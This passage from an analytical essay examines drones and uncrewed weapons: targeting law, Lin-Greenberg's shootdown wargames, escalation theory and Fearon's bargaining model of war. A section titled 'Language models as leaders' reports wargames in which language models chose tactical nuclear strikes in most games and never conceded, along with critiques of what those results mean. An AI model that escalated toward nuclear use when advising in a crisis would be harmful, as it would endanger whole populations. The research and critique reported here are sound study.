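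Defensive fire can also endanger civilians. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Polish and NATO leaders concluded that Ukrainian air defences had probably fired it at incoming Russian missiles. On the night of 9 September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. The most visible damage was to a house in the village of Wyryki, which Polish newspapers reported had been hit by a missile from one of the fighters. In January 2020, hours after Iran's missiles hit the Iraqi bases, Iranian forces expecting an American reply mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

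In the Gulf, debris that apparently came from an attack killed Saleh Ahmed, a Bangladeshi man delivering water in Ajman, on the first day of the war. Intercepting a missile headed for a city reduces risk, because it saves more people than the fragments are likely to hurt. If the missile is headed for an air base, intercepting it shifts risk from soldiers to the people under the debris. Interceptor crews have seconds to decide and often can't tell which target the missile is headed for.

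### Countries that host the attacker's forces

An army that flies uncrewed aircraft still needs foreign bases. A pilot in Nevada can steer an MQ-9 by satellite, but another crew usually has to launch and land it at a runway much closer to the war. The country that owns the runway takes on some of the danger. Iranian drones struck the Omani ports of Duqm and Salalah, which American forces use, even though Oman had mediated between Washington and Tehran.

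Iran's military command claimed the right to attack "every point that serves as the origin of aggression". This confuses whether a site is a lawful target with whether its host country is a party to the war. Under the law of war, a runway from which aircraft take off to bomb Iran is a military target, whoever owns it. But the prevailing view, according to The New Arab's *Why Iran cannot legally justify its attacks*, is that a foreign base does not make its host a party to the war, particularly if the host neither authorised the operations nor helped with them. A host that knowingly lets another state attack from its soil has a weaker case, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers such help when the attack is itself an aggression. Even then, a hotel near the base would remain a civilian building.

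### Operators, factories and data centres far from the front

An army may attack enemy soldiers wherever they are, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. A drone pilot in the armed forces is therefore a lawful target both at a control station in Nevada and asleep at home. This is uncomfortable for governments that bomb militants in their homes, because the same reasoning would apply to a pilot's home in a Las Vegas suburb. The attacker would have the same duty to weigh the harm to the family.

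Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An intelligence officer who steers a drone or picks the target of a particular strike probably does so, but a programmer who improves the drone's software for a company usually doesn't. Lawyers disagree about when adjusting a system during an operation counts as direct participation.

A building or piece of equipment is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A drone factory normally meets both conditions, but its workers remain civilians, so an attacker has to count them when judging whether the harm would be excessive. In April 2024 Ukrainian drones flew more than 1,000 kilometres to attack the industrial zone in Tatarstan where Russia builds its version of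 the Shahed. They hit a workers' hostel and injured at least a dozen people.

A data centre is harder to classify because it may hold both an army's targeting software and a hospital's records. Military use can make it a lawful target. But if the army can switch within seconds to copies of the software running elsewhere, destroying one building may bring no definite military advantage. Lawyers also disagree about whether the loss of a hospital's records counts as civilian harm.

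In March a news outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards listed American consulting and investment firms in Dubai as legitimate targets. Human Rights Watch pointed out in response that American ownership or ties do not make a company a legitimate target. The tanker in Bahrain had once been under contract to move fuel for the American military, but it was a civilian ship in a repair yard when the drones hit it.

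The rules on precautions and excessive harm still protect people who live near a lawful target, but Additional Protocol I also requires the defending government to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military targets in or near densely populated areas. Remote control makes that duty easier to meet, because operators who can work thousands of kilometres from the front have little military need to work in a city. If an army puts them there because the offices are convenient, it exposes the neighbours to avoidable danger. The workers at Al Kharj lived 15 kilometres from the base, so a small buffer zone around it would not have been enough.

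### Wars without such retaliation

Many one-sided campaigns have not led to retaliation against civilians or third countries. *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?* (2011) found no significant effect of drone strikes on later militant violence in Afghanistan between 2007 and 2010. This is a weak test of Kahn's prediction, because the Taliban could attack American soldiers.

E-International Relations calls NATO's bombing in the 1999 Kosovo war "the first riskless war in history". Many crews flew from Italy, just across the Adriatic, but Serbia did not attack civilians there or in any other NATO country. It had few weapons that could reach them and a strong reason to avoid provoking a ground invasion. Serbian forces did attack civilians within their reach, driving some 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo during the war. However, they had begun the expulsions before the bombing,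 and historians dispute how much the bombing sped them up.

In both 1986 and 2011, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, could do little harm to the crews of the aircraft bombing his country. After American aircraft bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in April 1986, Libya fired two missiles at the Italian island of Lampedusa, but both missed. In December 1988 a Libyan agent's bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. In 2011 NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces for seven months. That July he threatened to attack homes and offices in Europe, but he had not done so by the time rebels killed him in October.

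## Escalation when the loss is a machine

An opponent who cannot reach an attacker's soldiers may shoot at the attacker's machines instead. Whether the conflict then escalates, meaning that it intensifies or spreads to new places or parties, depends largely on the government that owned the machine, which can ignore the loss, protest, or bomb whoever fired. Critics of drones have long feared escalation because leaders who can fight safely may pick more fights. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, agrees that drones lead to more clashes, but he thinks each clash is less likely to escalate because a government has little reason to go to war over a broken machine.

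### Less to prevent and less to avenge

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) expects governments to retaliate less forcefully for the loss of an uncrewed aircraft than for the loss of a crewed one, which he calls "remote-controlled restraint". A government that has lost an aircraft may retaliate to destroy the missile battery before it fires again, or to deter further attacks. These reasons are stronger when the attack did more harm, and a large response to a small harm may provoke something worse. Leaders may also be angry, and angry people take more risks to punish a wrong. Losing a machine does little harm and makes few people angry, so the response should be weaker, giving the other side less reason to retaliate in turn.

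A government can also lose a drone quietly. Lin-Greenberg's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, describes how the United States generally refused during the Cold War to acknowledge reconnaissance drones that its rivals had shot down, even after those rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. Governments find it harder to disown a pilot. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, a summit between President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, collapsed.

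In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says he thinks the summit would very probably have gone ahead if the U-2 had been a drone. In his view, Washington would have ignored the loss, and Moscow would have been too embarrassed to admit that a foreign aircraft had entered its airspace. Soviet embarrassment is doubtful, since Khrushchev announced the shootdown himself. But the American cover story, that a weather plane had strayed off course, collapsed because the pilot, Powers, was alive to contradict it, which a drone could not have done.

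### Seven games about one aircraft

Real shootdowns differ in too many ways to compare easily, so Lin-Greenberg simulated the same one several times with a single change. He recruited 28 people with military experience, from enlisted soldiers to a colonel. Half of them had worked in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team played an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander.

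In the scenario, the invented country of Katunia has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile destroys an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Three teams read that the aircraft was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died, while the other four teams read that it was an MQ-1 Predator drone.

| What the teams did or discussed | Crew of four lost (3 teams) | Drone lost (4 teams) |
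|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 3 | 0 |
| Planned a recovery operation inside Katunia | 2 | 1, "if easy" |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 2 | 0 |
| Feared that retaliation would escalate | 2 | 4 |
| Worried about looking weak | 2 | 3 |

The teams that lost a drone chose milder responses. One moved later flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the shootdown. Another planned fighter escorts for future drones, threatened sanctions unless Katunia withdrew its anti-aircraft weapons, and threatened strikes if Katunia fired again. A third chose a diplomatic protest, a higher alert and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth chose a show of force near the disputed area. Players joked about the loss. An Army officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and the officer's team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator".

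Nobody joked like that about the MC-12. An Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, these teams recommended limited strikes. One team would hit a single missile site from Dakastan's side of the border, after overruling an officer who wanted to threaten force first. Another chose military hangars, partly to keep casualties low. The third planned to attack only the forces and installations that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

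With only seven games, the result could be luck. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whatever they read, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. The difference is therefore probably real, but seven games are too few to estimate its size well. Even if half of all such teams would recommend strikes after losing a drone, all four teams that lost one would hold back about one time in 16.

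The results also count against part of the theory. Lin-Greenberg expected teams that lost a drone to worry less about their country's reputation, yet three of the four worried about it. They wanted to prevent the next attack and thought a warning would be enough. The games could not show whether they were right, because nobody played Katunia and each game stopped at the first reply. If Katunia had shot down a second drone, the team that had threatened strikes would have had to carry out its threat or back down.

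The two versions of the story also differed in cost and deaths. A Predator cost a little over $4 million and an MC-12 about $17 million, though the teams that lost a crew never mentioned money. More importantly, four people died in the version with a crew. Lin-Greenberg separated the crew's presence from its death in a survey of 158 American officers. In some versions of the survey's story the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, and in others he was captured or rescued. Officers chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or a limited air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone, even compared with the stories in which the pilot survived. They may have regarded firing at a crewed aircraft as an attempt to kill, even when the pilot survived.

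Officers advise presidents, who make the final decision and have sometimes been more cautious than the three teams that lost a crew in the games. In October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's authorisation and killed its pilot. President Kennedy did not attack the missile sites in response, but said he would if they fired on more aircraft. In 1969 North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane with 31 Americans on board. The United States mobilised a large force but did not strike. If governments often don't retaliate for the loss of a crew either, using drones reduces the chance of retaliation by less than the games suggest.

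### Turkey in 2015 and Iran in 2019

The closest real equivalent to Lin-Greenberg's experiment took place on Turkey's border with Syria in autumn 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a drone that had strayed into its airspace and that American officials suspected was Russian. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly respond. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Lin-Greenberg writes that Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions, and took steps to stop Russian tourists from visiting Turkey.

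The two shootdowns differed in more than the presence of a pilot. Rebels on the ground shot the pilot as he parachuted, so when Russia bombed rebels near the crash site, it was also attacking the people who had killed him. The jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in six weeks, and a government may tolerate one shootdown more easily than two. Still, it is hard to believe that Moscow would have responded the same way to the loss of a second drone. Even after losing a pilot, Russia did not attack Turkish territory.

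In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said afterwards, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He said he called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He thought that was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

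This is the best evidence for remote-controlled restraint, because the president gave the reason that Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts. It also shows that losing a drone carries some risk of retaliation, since a government came within minutes of killing people over one. Six months later, a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it two days later. Within a week of the contractor's death, an American drone had killed Qasem Soleimani.

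### More incidents, each less likely to grow

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. He argues that escalation is less likely because drones gather intelligence that may help to avert a more serious conflict, a drone attack offends the target's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft, and leaders are less inclined to hit back when they lose a drone. The Center for International Policy's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons* quotes his phrase for the outcome, "more but milder conflicts". Vercesi (2026), in an account of a February 2026 talk also titled *The Remote Revolution*, reports that Lin-Greenberg called the first tendency the moral hazard effect and the second the escalation control effect.

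Incidents become more frequent partly because the other side also behaves differently when no crew is at risk. NATO countries usually try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, destroying it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) points out that flying like this would have broken an American–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew. Lin-Greenberg found the same tendency in another wargame, and he accepts that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down.

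The total danger is the expected number of escalations, which is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that any one of them escalates.

| Invented figures | Incidents a year | Chance that one escalates | Expected escalations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Drones, three times as many incidents | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Drones, ten times as many incidents | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |

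On these figures, drones make escalation rarer if they cause fewer than five times as many incidents as crewed aircraft did. Nobody has measured either factor well enough to tell which row is realistic. Lin-Greenberg's shootdown games examine the chance of escalation after a shootdown, so they cannot show how many incidents drones add.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising its political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. The dissertation also found that robots made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention, which fits the weak effect of drones on European opinion. The number of incidents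 could therefore rise even if voters hardly care whether people or machines do the fighting.

The chance of escalation may not stay at 1 percent either. If governments learn that they can lose drones safely, they may send them on more provocative missions, such as flights over an enemy's capital or its nuclear forces.

The table also treats each incident as separate, although governments remember earlier ones. Lin-Greenberg concedes that repeated attacks on drones could bring a stronger response once the losses begin to cripple a state's operations, and that a state with a small fleet may reach that point sooner. Losing three reconnaissance drones matters little to a country with 300, but a country with six loses half its border surveillance and may fear that an attack is coming. Lin-Greenberg tested only the loss of one old aircraft from a very large air force. One of his players suggested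 that Katunia was "helping us out" by getting rid of it.

### When the machine does the killing

An incident counts as contained if the governments involved do not fight more widely afterward, even if it kills people. American drone strikes in Pakistan killed hundreds of civilians, but they count as contained because they did not start a war between the two countries.

The theory of remote-controlled restraint mainly concerns attacks on machines, and it is less convincing for attacks by them. Iran responded to Soleimani's death with missiles, and there is no sign that its leaders were less angry because the drone that killed him had no pilot on board. The United States has behaved similarly. Between October 2023 and late January 2024, Iranian-backed militias attacked American forces in the Middle East more than 150 times, and Washington responded with occasional limited strikes. Then one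 of the militias' drones killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In both cases, the deaths seem to have mattered far more than the type of aircraft that caused them.

Drones can also help turn a quiet dispute into a war. In 2020 Azerbaijan used them together with its ground forces to retake territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenians had held since the 1990s. More than 6,000 soldiers died in six weeks. The Center for International Policy rightly cites this war as an example of how drones widen a government's options, but the war does not fit well with the claim that conflicts involving drones stay small. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges the opposing view that cheap drones can make it easier to escalate a frozen conflict when they support conventional forces. His argument applies best to crises short of war,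 in which a drone flies instead of a crewed aircraft.

### Wargames with uncrewed fleets

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, reports a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, and both sides had large numbers of uncrewed and autonomous systems. Players could respond to each other, so the game shows what may happen after the first reply. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, describes the moves.

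1. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders. This had little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
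4. China then used submarines and ship-based drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port. It sank a cargo ship with no crew.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board, causing the first deaths of the game.
7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

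The American players said that they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

Up to the fifth move, the game fits Lin-Greenberg's theory. China attacked machines, perhaps because that seemed safe, and its opponents tolerated it at first. But as the losses accumulated, Japan and the United States lost patience. They had lost only machines, yet they were the first to kill, because the Chinese submarine they attacked had a crew. Lin-Greenberg's teams held back after losing one drone, but these players faced a blockade and a series of attacks.

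According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines make up most of the force, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. This combination is dangerous because the protected side may not realise how much harm its reply will do to an opponent whose sailors are still at sea. RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. All this comes from one game, and different players might have stopped at the failed blockade.

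The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had examined drones in a wider range of crises. Its *Game of Drones* describes a two-day wargame in October 2015 in which four teams played two major powers, a minor power and an armed group. They met in 12 invented scenarios, and control officers decided the outcome of each move. Teams could use drones, conventional forces or both, so the game shows what people do with drones when they have a choice, but it does not isolate the effect of drones as Lin-Greenberg's does.

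Players in a CNAS wargame took more risks with drones, sending them over rivals' territory in situations where they might not have sent a pilot. One major power used drones to help friendly forces in a conflict for which it had little political will. Teams readily shot down drones over their own territory and expected little backlash. Escorting a drone out was harder than escorting a crewed aircraft, because nobody knew how to communicate with its operator. CNAS concluded that drones lowered the tactical risk of an operation but raised the political risk, because they made governments more likely to get into a conflict. It also warned that players could misread what a drone's owner intended.

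CNAS suggested that a government might even want to lose a drone so that it could portray whoever shot it down as the aggressor. One team saw more value in using a crewed patrol aircraft, because an opponent who interfered with it would look more clearly like the aggressor. The first idea favors a drone and the second a crewed aircraft, but both rest on Lin-Greenberg's premise that an attack on people counts for more than an attack on a machine.

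In a later tabletop exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, the United States and China both sent large uncrewed fleets into a crisis in the South China Sea about six years in the future. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, existing rules for avoiding collisions either cover only crewed ships and aircraft or demand precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a lookout. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new rules even if China refused, because predictable behaviour by one side would still make accidents less likely. CNAS (2024) proposed wording for such rules. The exercise compared sets of rules, so it cannot show whether crewed fleets would have been safer.

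In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis games that varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI. Its paper on the games, *Algorithmic Stability*, reports that the level of adoption had no observable effect on the strategies of the players, who combined diplomatic, economic and military measures whatever the rival's AI could do.

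### Language models as leaders

In the games described so far, people made the main decisions and machines took some of the losses. Researchers have also run wargames in which language models, the software behind chatbots, made the decisions. News reports often present these games as evidence about military AI in general.

The best-known recent example is *AI Arms and Influence*, by the strategy scholar Payne (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

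Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that meant conceding something. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice further.

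In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and the wargaming researcher Andrew Reddie argue that it is a mistake to treat such results as evidence about human crises. Researchers use wargames to study human judgement, they argue, and a game between models shows only how the models behave. They suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept a defeat.

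*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that escalation may come from the design of the game. League and Dawson put models in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and the models found ways to avoid war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models began to use these weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne's models picked from a menu, so they cannot say which difference mattered. Payne similarly cannot isolate the effect of deadlines, because the games that had them also had different storylines.

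These games show very little about machines that only take losses, because Payne varied the crisis and the deadline but never compared losing a crew with losing a drone. His results are more relevant to RAND's other concern, a crisis in which software makes or shapes the decisions. A government that relied on advice from a model that never concedes might escalate even if its front line were entirely uncrewed.

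Researchers could give Lin-Greenberg's Katunia story to language models, and hundreds of runs would cost little. But the models would have no colleagues to mourn, and their answers could not show how much anger a real shootdown would cause. They might also repeat their training data. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what else happened in the game. A model that advised restraint after the loss of a Predator might be repeating Lin-Greenberg's article.

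Comparing models with people is more promising. In a NATO wargame about the Arctic, AI played the adversary. The participating defence attachés and outside specialists on Russia judged whether it had behaved plausibly, and NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that their assessments agreed in some areas. The same method could test whether a model reacts to the loss of a drone as officers do, although officers' answers in a game are only a rough guide to what a president would do.

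## Bargaining and deterrence when one side risks few lives

Governments usually make demands before they attack, and most disputes end in some kind of deal. Uncrewed weapons can change those deals even if nobody launches one. Drones shrink the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. Walsh and Schulzke argued that this should make war more common, but a smaller range does not start a war by itself. Whether war becomes more likely depends on what the two governments know about each other.

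### The bargaining range

The standard bargaining model of war comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something in a war, and wars usually end in a settlement, so Fearon starts from the puzzle of why the two sides don't agree on that settlement beforehand and avoid the losses.

In his example, two people are bargaining over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight instead, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is then worth $30 on average to each, so any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better than fighting.

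If robots cut one player's cost of fighting to $2, a fight is worth $48 to that player, who will turn down anything less. The splits that both players prefer to a fight now give this player between $48 and $70, rather than between $30 and $70. The range is little more than half as wide, but both players would still prefer a split that gives this player $60 and the other $40 to a fight.

Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and A and B suffer losses worth *a* and *b*. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, so a lower *a* narrows it by raising the least that A will accept.

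Fearon measures both costs against the value of the prize. A low *a* can mean that the war would do A little harm or that A cares a great deal about winning.

Lower war losses for A can leave B worse off even without any fighting. If A already holds $40 of the $100, its threat to fight for more is not credible when a fight is worth only $30 to A. If lower losses raise that value to $48, the threat becomes credible, and B does better to hand over the $8 or more needed to prevent a fight than to resist.

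Fearon needs three assumptions to show that there is always a range of settlements both sides prefer to war. The first is that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither government likes gambling with what is at stake. The third is that the two sides can divide the prize, or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere. He considers all three mild and, in support of the third, notes that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. If both governments dislike gambling, rather than being indifferent to it, a range exists even when war costs them nothing, so the absence of costs does not make war inevitable.

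### One demand and an opponent of unknown resolve

In the model, wars happen when a government misjudges how much the other side will accept. Suppose A knows *p* and its own cost *a*, but not B's cost *b*, which it considers equally likely to be any number between 0 and *C*. A makes one final demand for a share *x*, and B either accepts or fights.

1. B fights if war is worth more to it than what A would leave it, which happens when *b* is less than *x* − *p*.
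2. Let *d* stand for *x* − *p*, the amount A asks for beyond its chance of winning. The chance that B's cost is below *d*, and so the chance of war, is *d*/*C*.
3. A gets *p* + *d* if B accepts and *p* − *a* if B fights. On average it gets *p* + *d* − *d*(*d* + *a*)/*C*.
4. That average is highest when *d* = (*C* − *a*)/2, so A's best demand is *p* + (*C* − *a*)/2.
5. Dividing *d* by *C* gives the chance of war, 1/2 − *a*/(2*C*).

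The formulas hold when *a* is smaller than *C* and the demand is no more than the whole prize. If *a* is larger than *C*, A asks only for *p* and there is no war. When *a* is smaller than *C*, a larger demand gains A more if it is accepted but is more likely to be refused. The less A would lose in a war, the less a refusal hurts it, so it asks for more.

The table uses *p* = 0.5, an even chance of victory. The last two columns show each side's cost of war multiplied by the chance of war, as a share of the prize.

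| Invented figures | *a* | *C* | A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected war cost | B's expected war cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides send soldiers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 25% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Only A sends machines | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 47.5% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Both sides send machines | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 25% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

When A alone switches to machines, the chance of war nearly doubles. The two sides' combined expected losses from fighting fall slightly, from 6.3 to 5.5 percent of the prize, but B now bears most of them, and its own expected losses more than triple. This is close to risk transfer, although A may fight no more harshly than before. B is worse off because A bargains harder when it has less to lose.

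When both sides' losses from war fall by a factor of ten, the chance of war returns to 25 percent. In this model, lower losses make war more likely only when they fall for just one side.

### What the result depends on

The higher chance of war comes from A's uncertainty about what war would cost B, and A may know more than the model assumes. Suppose A is sure that war would cost B at least 0.1. The chance of war is then zero if A sends soldiers and 30 percent if it sends machines. If A is sure that the cost to B is at least 0.2, half the highest possible cost, A's best demand is one that B will always accept, even if war costs A nothing. Better intelligence could therefore cancel the effect of replacing soldiers with machines. But A needs to know how much suffering B's leaders would tolerate, and a drone over a missile base shows only how many launchers B has there.

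The reassuring result in the last row of the table is also fragile, because the chance of war returns to 25 percent only because A's uncertainty shrinks along with the costs. Governments can also disagree about who would win, and lower costs do not resolve that disagreement. Suppose each side believes it has a 60 percent chance of victory. If war costs each of them 0.2, each will settle for 0.4, and they can agree. If war costs each only 0.02, each insists on 0.58, and no division of the prize satisfies both. High costs can therefore make a settlement possible even when both sides are overconfident, and two such governments might fight with robot armies when they would have compromised with conscripts.

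Such errors are common because governments keep their strengths secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not correct the Russians' mistake without giving away knowledge its plan depended on. Fearon suspects that differences of judgement matter even more than secrets, because analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions about a complicated war. Such disagreement seems especially likely when the main weapon is new software that nobody has seen in a large battle.

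Another simplification is that A makes only one, final demand. In real talks, A could ask for less after a refusal, which would give B a reason to refuse at first even if war would ruin B.

The model also treats each country as a single person who bears the losses from the wars he starts. Fearon deliberately sets aside leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. If such a leader mainly fears the political damage from soldiers' deaths, machines may reduce the leader's private *a* much more than the country's. Neither *a* nor *b* includes harm to people in a third country if neither government cares about it.

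### Fighting before the robots are ready

Even governments that know everything about each other may fight if they cannot trust a deal to last. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war would settle the matter for good at a loss of 0.2 to each side. A's chance of winning is 0.5 today, but it will be 0.9 next year, when its robots are ready. If B fights now, it can expect 4.8, which is half of the ten years' total minus its loss from the war. If B waits, A can give it at most 1 this year. From next year, B could expect only 0.7 from fighting over the remaining nine years, so A would have no reason to offer it more. Waiting therefore gives B at most 1.7. B attacks now, even though A would gladly promise it a fair share, because nobody could hold A to the promise.

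Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme version of this fear in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Some writers expect that very capable AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could secure the outcomes it wanted indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, but point out that rivals who believed it was might attack to prevent it. A promise not to abuse the advantage would be hard to trust, because a government that planned to break the promise could wait until it was strong enough. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether the advantage is real, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use the advantage against them. Modest reassurance may be enough to keep such a rival from starting a war that could turn nuclear.

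Ordinary robot armies should cause a milder form of the problem. They take years to build, and rivals can build their own in the meantime, so the balance of power is less likely to shift as suddenly as in the example.

### Major powers and a third country

The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, submitted in August 2023 and published nearly three years later, puts more weight on the attacker's prospects of success. Two of the effects it describes, lower costs of fighting and greater political benefits from it, amount to a lower *a* in Fearon's model. Better prospects of success instead raise *p*, which does not appear in the formula for the chance of war. If everybody knows that A has grown stronger, A demands more and B gives more. The dissertation may differ from the model because it considers a third country. A small country caught between two major powers cannot always buy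 off the aggressor, whose decision depends largely on whether the other major power will step in.

The dissertation concludes that each effect would add only marginally to the temptation. Moral arguments changed Russian support for an intervention the most, while the use of robots had no significant effect on it. The evidence covers one public and one scenario, and Russians may be careful about what they tell pollsters on military matters. It still counts against the idea that reducing casualties makes war more tempting mainly by winning over voters, at least in a country whose government does not depend on them. Better odds of winning or lower costs could tempt Moscow even if Russians did not care who did the fighting.

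The dissertation advises the United States to use technology to improve its chances of winning and to lower the cost of mobilising, rather than to lower the cost of fighting. Allies would then have more reason to believe that the United States will help them, and aggressors would have more reason not to attack. This advice conflicts with an older theory of deterrence, which holds that mobilisation is convincing because it is expensive.

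### Wars that settle little

Wars that risk few lives may also last longer. Some wars end because both sides learn from the fighting who would win and how much each would suffer to win, until they can agree on terms. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that a war between robot armies would reveal who had the better robots, but little about how much either side cared about winning. He contrasts it with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation and put to death the citizens whom the computer counts as casualties. That war would show how much loss each planet could stand, but not how well it could fight.

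Gartzke expects automation to make wars more frequent and less decisive, because a government that has lost its robots can still refuse to give in, build more and try again. The winner must then offer generous terms, destroy the factories or start killing people. He cites the bombing of Iraq in 1991, which did great damage but did not make Saddam Hussein withdraw his troops from Kuwait; a ground army drove them out.

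*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) also warns that reducing the number of combatants may make wars harder to stop. It notes that General Matthew Ridgway cautioned in the 1950s against relying on air and naval power to do the work of ground troops.

The war in Ukraine complicates the argument that losses teach governments when to settle. Both sides used vast numbers of drones and still lost huge numbers of soldiers, yet the war went on for years. If high losses were enough, it should have ended sooner. A conflict with few deaths on one side is a better test. The American war with Iran was one, and it fits Gartzke's account fairly well because it continued after both a ceasefire and a preliminary deal.

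Gartzke also predicts that the weaker side should give way without a war when it is obvious that the side with robots will win. Automation may then bring peace to some places and move the fighting to disputes that used to be too marginal to fight over. A count of wars would not show that concessions had replaced fighting.

### Why a signal may need to cost something

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected harm too great or success too unlikely. The opponent has to believe the threat, but governments have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Fearon illustrates this by letting B make a speech before A makes its demand. If B loses nothing by making the speech, it will claim to be ready to fight whether or not it is, so A learns nothing and makes the same demand it would have made without the speech.

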